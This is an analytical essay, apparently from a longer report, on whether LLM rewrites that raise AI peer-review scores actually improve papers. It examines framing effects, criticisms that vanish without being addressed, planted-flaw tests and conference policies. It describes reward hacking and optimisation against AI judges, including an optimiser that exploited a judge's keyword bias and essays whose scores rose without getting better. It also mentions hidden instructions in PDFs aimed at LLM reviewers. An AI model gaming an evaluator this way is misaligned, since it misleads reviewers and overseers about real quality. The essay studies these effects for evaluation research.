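A score gain can hold up on fresh reviews and with outside reviewers and still leave open whether the paper got better. Researchers who study rewriting often conclude that the evaluator made a mistake, by an argument with three premises:

1. The rewrite left the science unchanged.
2. A rating of scientific merit should depend only on the science.
3. The rating rose.

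If all three are true, the evaluator responded to something it should have ignored.

### Testing the premises

Whether the rating really rose is a statistical question, which fresh, unselected reviews can settle. The other two premises are harder to judge.

In most of the experiments, "unchanged" science means that the data, equations and tables stay the same, but the claims can change. A broader claim doesn't justify a higher rating, since it needs more support. Loose limits on rewriting justify a higher rating only when the rewriter added something useful, such as a correct explanation or analysis.

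The premise that a rating should depend only on the science is also too strict, because review forms ask about more than that. Baumann and colleagues prompted their AI reviewers to consider clarity alongside quality, significance and originality, and to reward authors for being open about limitations. Li and colleagues accept that clarity matters and object only when framing changes judgements of merit. Their version of the premise is better, and it fits the evidence that framing moved the grades for soundness and contribution more than the grade for presentation.

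But even a soundness grade is an estimate based on the text. A reviewer can't give credit for a proof they can't follow, so clearer writing can reveal merit that was already there. If q is the paper's merit, a good reviewer's rating is E(q | text), the expected merit given the text. Rewriting the text can change this rating even though q stays the same.

But clearer writing should reveal weaknesses as well as strengths. For a reviewer whose ratings are right on average for both kinds of text,

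average of E(q | clearer text) = average of q = average of E(q | original text)

Scores should therefore rise for some papers and fall for others. The average could still rise if the reviewer had underrated unclear papers, but that would mean the original ratings were biased.

The results don't look much like revealed merit. In Li and colleagues' experiment, assertive statements of novelty scored higher than cautious ones for nearly every paper, although clearer statements should have exposed some weak contributions. Papers that human reviewers had rated highly should also have had more merit to reveal. Yet rewrites that combined all the favourable kinds of framing gained less for papers that humans had rated 6 or 7 than for those rated from 1 to 3. (The human reviewers read the originals, so they could have missed the same hidden merit.)

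Li and colleagues also used a stricter prompt, which instructed the AI reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The score gap between emphasising the evidence and playing it down was 0.72 points under this prompt, compared with 0.46 under the standard one. This makes it even less likely that the gap came from rewarding good writing. Either the models did not follow the instruction or the framing changed their scientific assessment.

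Still, a pair of ratings can at most show that the evaluator is inconsistent, not which rating is wrong. If a paper's rating rises from 5 to 6 without any relevant change, the original version may have deserved a 6.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the caching paper also reports a 30% cut in memory use, but only in a table near the end, and the revision moves this result to the abstract. The AI reviewer had the whole paper both times, so if the rating rises because the reviewer had overlooked the table, the mistake was in the first review. The text is also better, because people who read only the abstract now learn about the result. The one risk is that the result sounds more general in the abstract than in the table, for example if memory use fell on only one of the three datasets.

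Now suppose the original states that caching slows down translation for documents of more than 2,000 words, and the revision deletes this sentence. The experiments are the same, but the paper is worse because it will mislead anyone who translates long documents. If the rating rises, the author is at fault, since a reviewer can't take account of a fact that is no longer in the paper. The evaluator is at fault only if the paper still contains the evidence, perhaps in a graph of running time against document length.

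The most difficult case is a limitation rewritten as a design choice. The original reads, "We tested only single sentences." The revision reads, "We focus on single sentences because most translation systems process text one sentence at a time." Both versions tell the reader what was tested, and the revision adds a reason. If the reason is true and guided the choice, the reader has learned something and a slightly higher rating is defensible. If the authors tested only single sentences because they ran out of time, the revision is misleading, though no reviewer could tell that from the paper.

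A reviewer can, however, check whether the reason answers the criticism. The paper still has no results for longer texts, so that objection should remain. The reviewer that raised a paper's score from 3 to 6 on the same evidence did this badly, since it praised two datasets merely because the revision called them complementary.

### The reply that rewriting improves papers

Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can help authors make papers more readable and correct, but they give several reasons why the rewrites in their study are still a problem. No human oversees the process. The changes are purely textual and optimised for an AI reviewer's preferences. Authors are responsible for everything they submit, so they risk committing plagiarism or misconduct without knowing it. The rewrites also make papers more alike, even if each one becomes clearer.

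Most of these points are sound, but they don't show that the higher ratings were undeserved. The points about oversight and responsibility concern the author's conduct. The point about similarity is the strongest part of the reply, because similarity would harm the literature as a whole even if every paper improved. Only the point about the AI reviewer's preferences bears on the ratings, and it describes the rewriter's goal rather than its results. The same prompts also included instructions to fix unclear explanations and answer the reviewer's questions.

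Baumann and colleagues counted words and inspected five of the rewritten papers to show that the rewrites did not improve the papers. An invented ablation makes a paper worse whatever its score. But they also found a new section on societal impact in a paper about generating undetectable deepfakes, and they concede that this was not a bad idea. They did not ask human readers to compare the versions, which GPT-5.1 listed as a weakness in its review of an earlier draft of their paper. The experiment therefore shows that unchecked rewrites can raise ratings, but not what share of them made the papers worse.

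### Revisions that human readers preferred

Zhao and colleagues did ask human readers. Their system, APRES, first searches for a rubric that predicts how often a paper will be cited. One LLM proposes criteria, another scores papers on them, and a statistical model uses the scores to predict citations a year after publication. The system keeps the rubric with the smallest error and tries to improve it. The data came from 26,707 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS.

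The best rubrics missed a paper's citation count by slightly less than 2 on average, compared with about 5 for predictions based on human reviewers' scores. These figures are hard to interpret because the papers averaged only 2.07 citations. If the test papers were typical, predicting zero for every paper would also have missed by about 2, and always predicting the average would have missed by at most about 4.1. But Zhao and colleagues report 5.3 for always predicting the average. The test papers may have been cited more than the rest. If they weren't, the rubrics predict citations much less well than they seem to.

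APRES then uses the rubric to revise papers. An LLM reviewer scores the paper from 0 to 10 on each criterion and comments on it, and a rewriter proposes edits to the text but not the tables. The reviewer scores the result, and the system continues from the best version for up to 120 rounds. With OpenAI's o3, the average score rose by 3.33 points for borderline papers, 2.98 for clear rejections and 1.67 for clear acceptances. When the rewriter didn't see the rubric, borderline papers gained only 1.24 points, but this comparison favours the full system because the same rubric measured the gain.

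Better writing alone can't explain an increase of 3.33 points. The rubric that Zhao and colleagues print has 61 criteria, and only six are about writing and presentation. If all six had risen from 0 to 10 and the others had stayed the same, the average would have risen by 0.98 points. The rest must come from criteria for the problem, literature, methods, results, novelty and impact. Rewriting can improve some of these, such as how fully the paper describes its method or discusses its limitations, but it should hardly change others, such as data quality and the advance over earlier work.

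The human test is better evidence that the papers improved. Three people who had or were working towards relevant PhDs compared each of 364 pairs without knowing which version was the revision. At least two of them preferred the revision in 287 pairs, or 79%. Of the individual votes, 74% favored the revision. The 95% interval Zhao and colleagues report, from 70.1% to 79.0%, seems to be for this lower figure.

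Readers clearly preferred the revised text, but this doesn't show that it deserved a higher rating for its science. The annotators' instructions describe a comparison between excerpts, such as abstracts or introductions, with the same scientific contribution. Annotators judge mainly the quality of the writing, but also which version makes the work's significance more apparent and compelling, so a version could win by being more persuasive. Zhao and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the rewriter left the scientific content intact.

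### Criticisms that disappear

If a revision answers a criticism, the next review should no longer contain it, but a check in *LLM-REVal* shows that criticisms can also disappear without being answered. In this simulation, LLMs revised low-scoring papers in response to AI reviews, with up to six rounds of review. The paper's current version uses GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewers. After one revision, scores for human-written papers rose by 0.26 to 0.30 points. All three reviewers had scored these papers below 6, so some of the increase is probably regression to the mean.

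The researchers then examined 22 papers by hand. They collected the criticisms that appeared in reviews of the original but not in reviews of the revision, and two annotators checked whether the revised text addressed them. They set aside 56 criticisms that no rewording could fix, such as requests for a new baseline. Of the other 174, the revisions addressed 81, or 47%.

The researchers see this as consistent with the higher scores, and it shows that guided revision fixes real problems. But all 230 criticisms were absent from the next reviews. If the 56 unfixable ones are included, about two-thirds disappeared even though the revision had not addressed them. An AI reviewer doesn't list the same points every time, so many would probably also have been absent from a second review of the unchanged paper. That control would show how many of the unaddressed criticisms disappeared because of the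 rewriting. Without it, a shorter list of weaknesses is poor evidence that the paper improved.

### Papers about risks and limitations

*LLM-REVal* also found papers whose scores stayed low even after the system revised them repeatedly. Most were about the risks or limits of AI systems, such as fairness audits, analyses of model failures and studies of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safety rules). Over five revisions, their average score went from 5.00 to 4.75 with GPT-5.5, from 5.60 to 5.15 with DeepSeek and from 5.70 to 5.75 with Gemini. Human reviewers had given them average ratings between 4.5 and 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several.

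These low averages are unsurprising, since the researchers chose the papers because they kept scoring low. In a more informative comparison, the researchers paired each paper about limitations with a paper proposing a new method that had received the same human rating. The AI reviewers scored the papers about limitations 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. If this group included the papers chosen for their low scores, the selection inflates the gap, but the gap has the same direction for all three models.

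A low score can therefore reflect a paper's topic rather than its quality, and revision may not help. Tone may be part of the reason. Among human-written papers, scores fell as the number of negative words in the abstract rose. Among LLM-written papers, whose abstracts stayed positive in tone, scores rose with the number of negative words. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a rewriter could raise the score of a fairness audit by making its findings sound less serious. Readers would be worse off if the seriousness of the findings was the point of the paper.

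### Essays whose scores rose without improvement

Researchers noticed that a text's score can improve without the text getting better before AI peer review became common. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied this with 23 college application essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without improving what the score is meant to measure. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and wrote comments, and the author then revised the essay.

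Three people scored each version by the same rubric. No annotator saw two versions of the same essay, so they could not reward a draft just for improving on the last one. With GPT-3.5, the human scores and the judge's scores were similar at first. Then the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's did not. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human scores were still rising at the end.

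A second copy of the same model scored each essay with the same rubric but without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. This counts against Pan and colleagues' explanation that author and judge share weaknesses because they are the same model, since the second copy had those weaknesses too but did not inflate the scores. The inflation must have depended on the earlier drafts and comments that the judge saw.

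The gap between the judge's scores and the humans' was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. With only 23 essays per setting, the comparison could easily have missed a real gap. The models are also old. AI reviewers in the peer-review experiments usually see only the current version, so the score gains in those experiments need a different explanation from the one for GPT-3.5's essay scores.

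Later studies have found similar gaps between score and quality in other settings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the optimiser that exploited its judge's bias toward keywords did so by starting every explanation with a stock opening that added nothing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes LLMs trained for counselling and creative writing, which were rewarded for answers that scored well with a reward model, a model that stands in for human preferences. The reward model's scores kept rising, but after a while the LLMs did worse on separate benchmarks of quality. Training with added penalties usually produced lower reward-model scores but better final benchmark results. Training changes the model itself and involves far more optimisation than revising one paper, so these results show what can happen under strong optimisation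 pressure, not how often it happens to a rewritten paper.

### Tests of real improvement

Three tests can help distinguish a better text from one that only scores higher: a blinded human comparison, a score from an evaluator not used in the revision, and a check of every claim.

In the human comparison, experts should read complete papers without knowing which version is the revision. They should say separately which version is easier to understand and which makes the stronger scientific case, because APRES's annotators could prefer a version for either reason. Ideally, each expert would rate only one version of a paper, as in Pan and colleagues' study, since a real reviewer never sees the two side by side. A paired comparison needs about 200 pairs, with one vote each, to detect a 60% preference for the revision.

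Confident wording can also sway human readers, so their preference for a rewrite doesn't prove that it is better. One test is to plant the same error in the original and the rewrite. Readers should find the error more often in the rewrite if it is clearer, and less often if it is only more persuasive.

An uninvolved evaluator is one that supplied no comments or scores during the revision and hasn't seen the earlier drafts. Vats and colleagues used one for part of their experiment. In one condition, their system revised papers in response to the conference's reviews and then to new AI reviews. In another, it got the same general self-review prompt every round. The AI reviewer that wrote the comments scored the guided papers much higher than those revised without reviews. An outside AI reviewer also scored later versions of the guided papers higher than earlier ones, which makes a real improvement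 plausible, especially since the system could add evidence. But the outside reviewer did not score the papers revised without reviews, so it is unclear whether it would also have scored the guided papers higher than those.

A second AI reviewer can rule out preferences specific to the first, but not preferences that LLMs share. In Baumann and colleagues' sample of 60 papers, ratings from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.49, while AI and human ratings had a correlation of only 0.15. Agreement between two AI reviewers is therefore weak evidence that human experts would agree too. The low correlation with human ratings doesn't show that the AI ratings were wrong, since human reviewers agreed with each other no better, with a correlation of 0.14.

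The outside evaluator also needs checking against human judgements on new material. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

The check of every claim deals with what the other two tests can miss, such as a deleted limitation. Somebody lists the claims in both versions, matches them up, and looks for the evidence behind each one that has changed. For the caching paper, part of the list might be:

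| Original | Revision | Change | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A table shows 30% lower memory use | The abstract also reports it | More prominent | Improvement, if equally precise |
| Caching slows down long documents | No mention | Missing | Worse |
| The authors tested only single sentences | They chose single sentences because most systems use them | New reason | Depends on whether the reason is true |
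| The speed-up may come from fewer memory reads | It comes from fewer memory reads | Stronger | Worse, unless the paper measures memory reads |

An LLM could draft such a list, preferably a different model from the one that did the rewriting, because that one might overlook its own changes. Readers can also use the list to check whether a criticism disappeared for a good reason. The revision resolved the criticism only if a new or changed claim addresses it and the paper supports that claim.

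The experiments by Kaneko and by Yang and colleagues both used outside AI reviewers and human checks of the content, but neither had people judge which version was better. APRES included that comparison but did not check the content claim by claim. A study that used all three tests would often find both improvements and losses in the same paper, such as a clearer introduction and a missing limitation. The author could then keep the new introduction and restore the limitation, even if that lowered the score.

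## Making evaluators respond to content more than wording

An author who restores an honest limitation shouldn't lose points merely for admitting what the results already show. For that, an evaluator needs two properties. Its scores should stay the same when only the wording changes, and they should change when the substance does. Let s(x) be the average score that a text x would get over many reviews. If x_w makes the same claims in other words, and x_d is a damaged version whose conclusions no longer follow from its results, then

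stability: s(x_w) − s(x) is close to 0

sensitivity: s(x) − s(x_d) is well above 0

Most of the experiments on rewriting measure only stability.

### An evaluator that never changes its score

An evaluator that gives every paper a 5 is perfectly stable, since no paraphrase or search can raise its scores, but it would also give a 5 to a paper with invented results.

Such an evaluator can even look accurate. Hatzel and colleagues compared LLM ratings of 984 papers with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, was off by an average of 0.70 points. Giving every paper a 2.5 would have been off by only 0.64, because most human ratings were fairly close to 2.5. But the LLMs could distinguish good papers from bad ones to some extent, which is impossible with a constant rating. GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with human ratings, though this figure uses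 the closest human rating of each paper, which raises the correlation. In Guo's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol was close to a constant evaluator, giving nearly every submission a 2.

A remedy can reduce the effect of rewording without improving the evaluator's judgment. Suppose a new prompt halves every difference between scores. The gain from assertive wording falls from 0.6 points to 0.3, but the penalty for an unsupported conclusion also falls, say from 1 point to 0.5. Assertive wording still offsets 60% of that penalty, and a conference that accepts the highest-ranked papers would accept the same ones as before.

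### Flaws that AI reviewers missed

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested both properties on the same papers. They took 133 accepted papers from machine-learning and language-processing conferences and had an LLM work out which results supported which conclusions, and which conclusions supported the main findings. The LLM then broke one of these links and edited the paper to match. The examples are invented:

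| Edited part | Change | Example from the caching paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | Drops a condition, turns a correlation into a cause, or reverses cause and effect | "Caching speeds up the translation of short sentences" loses its last three words |
| Conclusion | Adds a result that the experiments did not produce | "Caching saves 18%" gains "and 25% on long documents" |
| Result | Weakens a result on which a conclusion depends | The table now shows a saving of 3%, but the text still calls it large |

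For comparison, they made neutral versions with changes such as British instead of American spelling, passive instead of active sentences, small language errors or a different layout. In total, they had 391 flawed and 540 neutral versions. They ran twelve AI reviewer set-ups on these and on the originals, using models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. For each review, they recorded the score, the share of positive statements and the number of comments about soundness.

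The flaws had no significant effect on any of the three measures with any of the twelve reviewers. To rank the reviewers, Dycke and Gurevych calculated

z = |average effect of flaws − average effect of neutral edits| / standard deviation of the neutral effects

and averaged it over the three measures. The best reviewer reached 0.126. An artificial reviewer that they had programmed to mention each flaw and lower its score reached 1.70, so the method can detect a reviewer that notices the flaws. With this many versions, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation would probably have shown up too, so any effect that the experiment missed must be small.

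Some of the flaws were subtle, however. Three researchers checked a sample and judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but their agreement on this was low, partly because edits such as inserting the word "significant" are ambiguous. No human reviewers read the flawed papers, and they might also have missed the flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) cites an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

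The models are also old. Current ones are much better at checking an argument and may not fail in the same way. The experiment would be easy to repeat with them, and it could include the framing rewrites too. Each paper would then exist in four versions: sound and assertive, sound and cautious, flawed and assertive, flawed and cautious. A good reviewer's scores should differ far more between the sound and flawed versions than between the assertive and cautious ones.

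Dycke and Gurevych's reviewers also did poorly on stability, at least in their comments. The neutral edits hardly changed the average score, but reviews of the neutral and original versions shared only 27% to 57% of their points, depending on the reviewer. Most of the models were run with randomness set as low as possible. A spelling change could therefore alter much of the feedback an author reads, even though a broken argument had no detectable effect.

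### Stricter instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell the AI reviewer to be strict, as Li and colleagues did with their stricter prompt. These are the averages over both rewriters, all five reviewers and all six dimensions of framing:

| | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of the rewritten papers | 6.296 | 4.934 |
| Change from the original, all versions | +0.003 | +0.020 |
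| Change, positive versions | +0.137 | +0.184 |
| Change, negative versions | −0.131 | −0.154 |
| Gap between positive and negative | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Ratings fell sharply, but the average effect of rewriting stayed close to zero under both prompts because gains from positive framing cancelled losses from negative framing. The gap between the positive and negative versions grew by about a quarter, possibly because the standard prompt had put many papers near the top of the scale, where assertive wording could raise their ratings only slightly.

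The strict prompt also left the order of the papers much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two sets of ratings. A conference that accepts the best quarter of its submissions would accept mostly the same papers under either prompt. Strictness helps if ratings are too generous for a fixed threshold, but it did not make these reviewers less responsive to wording.

### Rewording papers before review

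If a score depends on the exact wording of an abstract, the conference could reword the abstract before the AI reviewer reads it. When Kaneko paraphrased the abstracts that the search had selected for their high scores, they lost part of their gain. In a second test, Kaneko kept the abstract unchanged and paraphrased between one and ten other paragraphs, since a conference wouldn't know which part an author had optimised. This reduced the gain by less, though the reduction grew as more paragraphs were paraphrased.

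The gradual decline also suggests that the original gain was not mainly luck. If the winning scores had been high mainly by chance, new reviews should have lowered them as soon as a single paragraph changed. But Kaneko describes the scores falling step by step from the level the search had reached. The inference about luck would not hold if something in the scoring kept the lucky reviews in the comparison.

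Kaneko does not report how the defence affects unoptimised papers. Plain paraphrases sometimes lose a detail or a hedge, and a conference that introduces an error into a paper and then marks the paper down for it would struggle to defend the decision. A fair test would also paraphrase the original papers and include papers with planted flaws, to check that the flaws remain after paraphrasing and still lower the score.

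Averaging over several paraphrases would be safer than relying on one. Dycke and Gurevych similarly recommend that researchers report an AI reviewer's average performance over several neutral versions of each paper. If incidental differences in wording give a paper's score a standard deviation of 0.4 points, averaging over eight independent paraphrases would reduce it to 0.14. But averaging reduces only effects that vary between paraphrases. A faithful paraphrase of "we are the first to" would keep the claim of priority, so the effects of framing would largely remain.

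### Looking for signs of optimisation

Kaneko also looked for traces of the search in the reviews. Larger score gains tended to come with higher perplexity in the AI reviewer's comments. The trend was slight, and it came from comparing reviews of the rewritten and original papers. A conference can't make that comparison because it receives only the version the author submits.

Even a much better sign of optimisation would flag many innocent authors' papers. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 submissions were optimised, and that a test catches 60% of them but also flags 20% of the rest. It would flag 300 optimised papers and 1,900 others, so only about 14% of the flagged papers would have been optimised.

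Detectors of AI-written text make fewer false accusations, but they detect AI use rather than strengthened claims. NeurIPS ran the detector Pangram on submissions to its 2026 position paper track, and 273 of 969 got an AI score of 100%. That score means the detector found substantial AI use throughout the paper. It doesn't show whether the LLM corrected the grammar or strengthened the claims, and assertive prose written without an LLM would pass.

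### Hidden models and panels

Keeping the reviewer model secret makes it harder to optimise for, but the protection is only partial because rewrites made for one AI reviewer usually raise scores with others too. Secrecy also conflicts with Baumann and colleagues' demand that conferences publish the model versions and prompts they use, so that outsiders can check them for bias. A conference could combine some secrecy with some openness by publishing a list of models and assigning one to each paper at random.

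A panel of different models helps more, because one model's quirks count for less in the average. Yang and colleagues' revisions gained 1.42 points with the model that had guided them and 0.88 with two others. With an equally weighted panel of all three, the gain would have been about 1.06 points. An author could still run the whole panel and optimise for its average.

Averaging scores across a panel does not remove a preference that its members share. A panel's average gap is the average of its members' gaps, so the five reviewers in Li and colleagues' experiment would still, as a panel, have rated positive framing of the evidence 0.59 points above negative framing. The panel would also reward positive framing more consistently than a single reviewer, because averaging reduces the random variation that sometimes hides the preference in a single rating.

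Adding models therefore helps with noise and with optimisation aimed at one reviewer, but does little about the penalty on caution. A panel would need at least one model that doesn't penalise caution, and conferences can identify such models only by testing them on matched rewrites.

### Corrections for length and style

Another approach is to correct the scores afterwards without changing the evaluator. If longer texts get higher scores, a statistician can estimate how much each extra page adds and subtract that amount.

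Two recent studies applied such corrections to judgements of reviews rather than papers. Kim and colleagues compared ICML 2026 reviews written under a policy that banned LLMs with those written under one that allowed limited use. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, rated the reviews under the permissive policy 0.08 points higher on a standardised scale from −2.5 to 2.5. These reviews were also longer, and correcting for length reduced the difference to 0.04. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that AI reviews covered more of the concerns raised by human reviewers than individual human reviews did, but that this advantage largely disappeared after a correction for length.

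Whether such a correction is fair depends on why longer reviews score higher. If a review is long because the reviewer found more problems, the correction takes away credit the review deserves. But length alone also seems to impress people. Kim and colleagues cite a NeurIPS 2022 experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that had been padded without adding useful information.

The same difficulty is worse for style. If confident papers score half a point higher on average and a conference subtracts half a point from each of them, the correction would be right for papers that exaggerate but would unfairly penalize those that are confident because their evidence is strong. Matched rewrites give a better estimate of the effect of wording than a comparison between papers, because the evidence is the same in both versions. But the size of the effect differs between models and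 changes when a provider updates one, and authors would soon learn which words trigger the correction.

Subtracting points from an AI reviewer's score also doesn't make the reviewer better at noticing problems in the content, such as an unsupported conclusion. Reviewers that search the literature or run a paper's code address this more directly, because they have evidence that doesn't depend on the author's wording.

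### The dispute over using AI reviewers now

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews. They say any automated reviewing must preserve the variety of expert opinion and must not let authors raise scores without improving the science. They want conferences to test for this before deploying a system, using plain LLM rewrites as well as hidden instructions. Even if a system passed, it would be unclear who is accountable for its mistakes.

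Their main argument is that averaging reduces human reviewers' errors more than AI reviewers' errors. Human reviewers are biased and inconsistent, but in different ways, so their errors partly cancel when a conference averages their scores. AI reviewers trained on similar data tend to make the same errors, which averaging can't remove. If an author finds wording that sways one AI reviewer, it will probably sway the others too.

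The evidence on framing supports this, since all five of Li and colleagues' reviewers leaned the same way. But human errors cancel only slowly. If the ratings of two reviewers have a correlation of r, the averages of two separate groups of n reviewers should have a correlation of

n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

In Baumann and colleagues' sample, r was 0.14 for human reviewers, so scores from two groups of four would have a correlation of only 0.39. Hatzel and colleagues found an r of 0.31 at another venue, which would raise that correlation to 0.64. In both cases, the scores still depend a good deal on chance. Human reviewers could also share a preference for confident prose, and Li and colleagues did not have people rate their rewrites.

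Baumann and colleagues also report that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than the scores in AI-generated reviews. When an accepted paper was compared with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This comparison gives human scores an advantage because most of the reviews behind each decision were human. The human averages therefore usually covered more reviews per paper, and the decisions themselves relied on those reviews.

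King and Worthington make the strongest opposing case. Their human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated their review's quality as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 papers, once with only the manuscript and the service's guidelines and once with a special prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews, which contained no invented sources.

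King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, in case the judge simply preferred AI prose, but they did not have Opus review reworded papers. The service also tells its reviewers to help the author rather than decide whether a paper meets a journal's standard, so the result is about advice, while the rewriting experiments are mostly about ratings. Both findings can be true, and together they favour AAAI's practice of adding AI comments without a score. This isn't a complete solution, because committee members read the comments, and rewriting can change those too.

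Baumann and colleagues' demand for testing is therefore most convincing for ratings that affect acceptance. A ban on AI comments would deprive authors and editors of advice they evidently value. It would also leave papers to human reviewers, whose response to rewording is largely untested.

### What conferences and journals allow

Conferences generally let authors use LLMs to improve their writing, but the rules for reviewers vary much more:

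- ICML 2026 had two policies. One banned LLMs, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review but not to judge the paper.
- NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submissions with LLMs that it hasn't approved.
- ICLR has its reviewers write a first report without AI. It treats a large mismatch between this report and the final review as misrepresentation, and may reject all of the reviewer's own papers as a penalty.
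- In finance, the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts, whereas the publisher of the *Journal of Financial Economics* bars them from uploading any part of a manuscript, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026).

Bans are difficult to enforce. ICML hid instructions in the PDFs it sent to reviewers under the ban, so that an LLM reading the file would include two particular phrases in its review. This caught 398 reviewers who were also authors, and ICML rejected 497 of their submissions. Many others probably went undetected. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM.

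ICML also assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies at random. Acceptance rates were almost the same, at 26.5% under the permissive policy and 27.0% under the ban. On 940 papers that had reviewers from both randomised groups, average ratings differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

This is good evidence about the policy but weaker evidence about the effect of LLM help. Pangram classified 48% of a sample of reviews from the banned group as human-written and 35% from the permissive group, so the policy changed the authorship of only about one review in eight. If LLM help had raised the ratings in those reviews by half a point, the overall difference would have been about 0.06, which is within the interval. Opposite effects could also have canceled out in the average, if LLM help raised the ratings of assertive papers and lowered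 those of cautious ones.

Two other trials from 2026 do not seem to have published results yet. NeurIPS gives reviewers different kinds of LLM help or none, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which reviewers had help. EMNLP, a language-processing conference, shows authors AI reviews only after they have replied to the human ones, and the AI reviews play no part in the decision. The EMNLP trial aims to measure how useful and factually accurate the AI reviews are, according to University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details — Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026).

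Neither design includes reworded papers. With the authors' consent, NeurIPS could add them by giving half the reviewers in each group a more cautiously worded version of the same paper. If the cautious version lost more points among reviewers with LLM help than among those without, the LLM's preference for confident wording would be influencing human reviewers.
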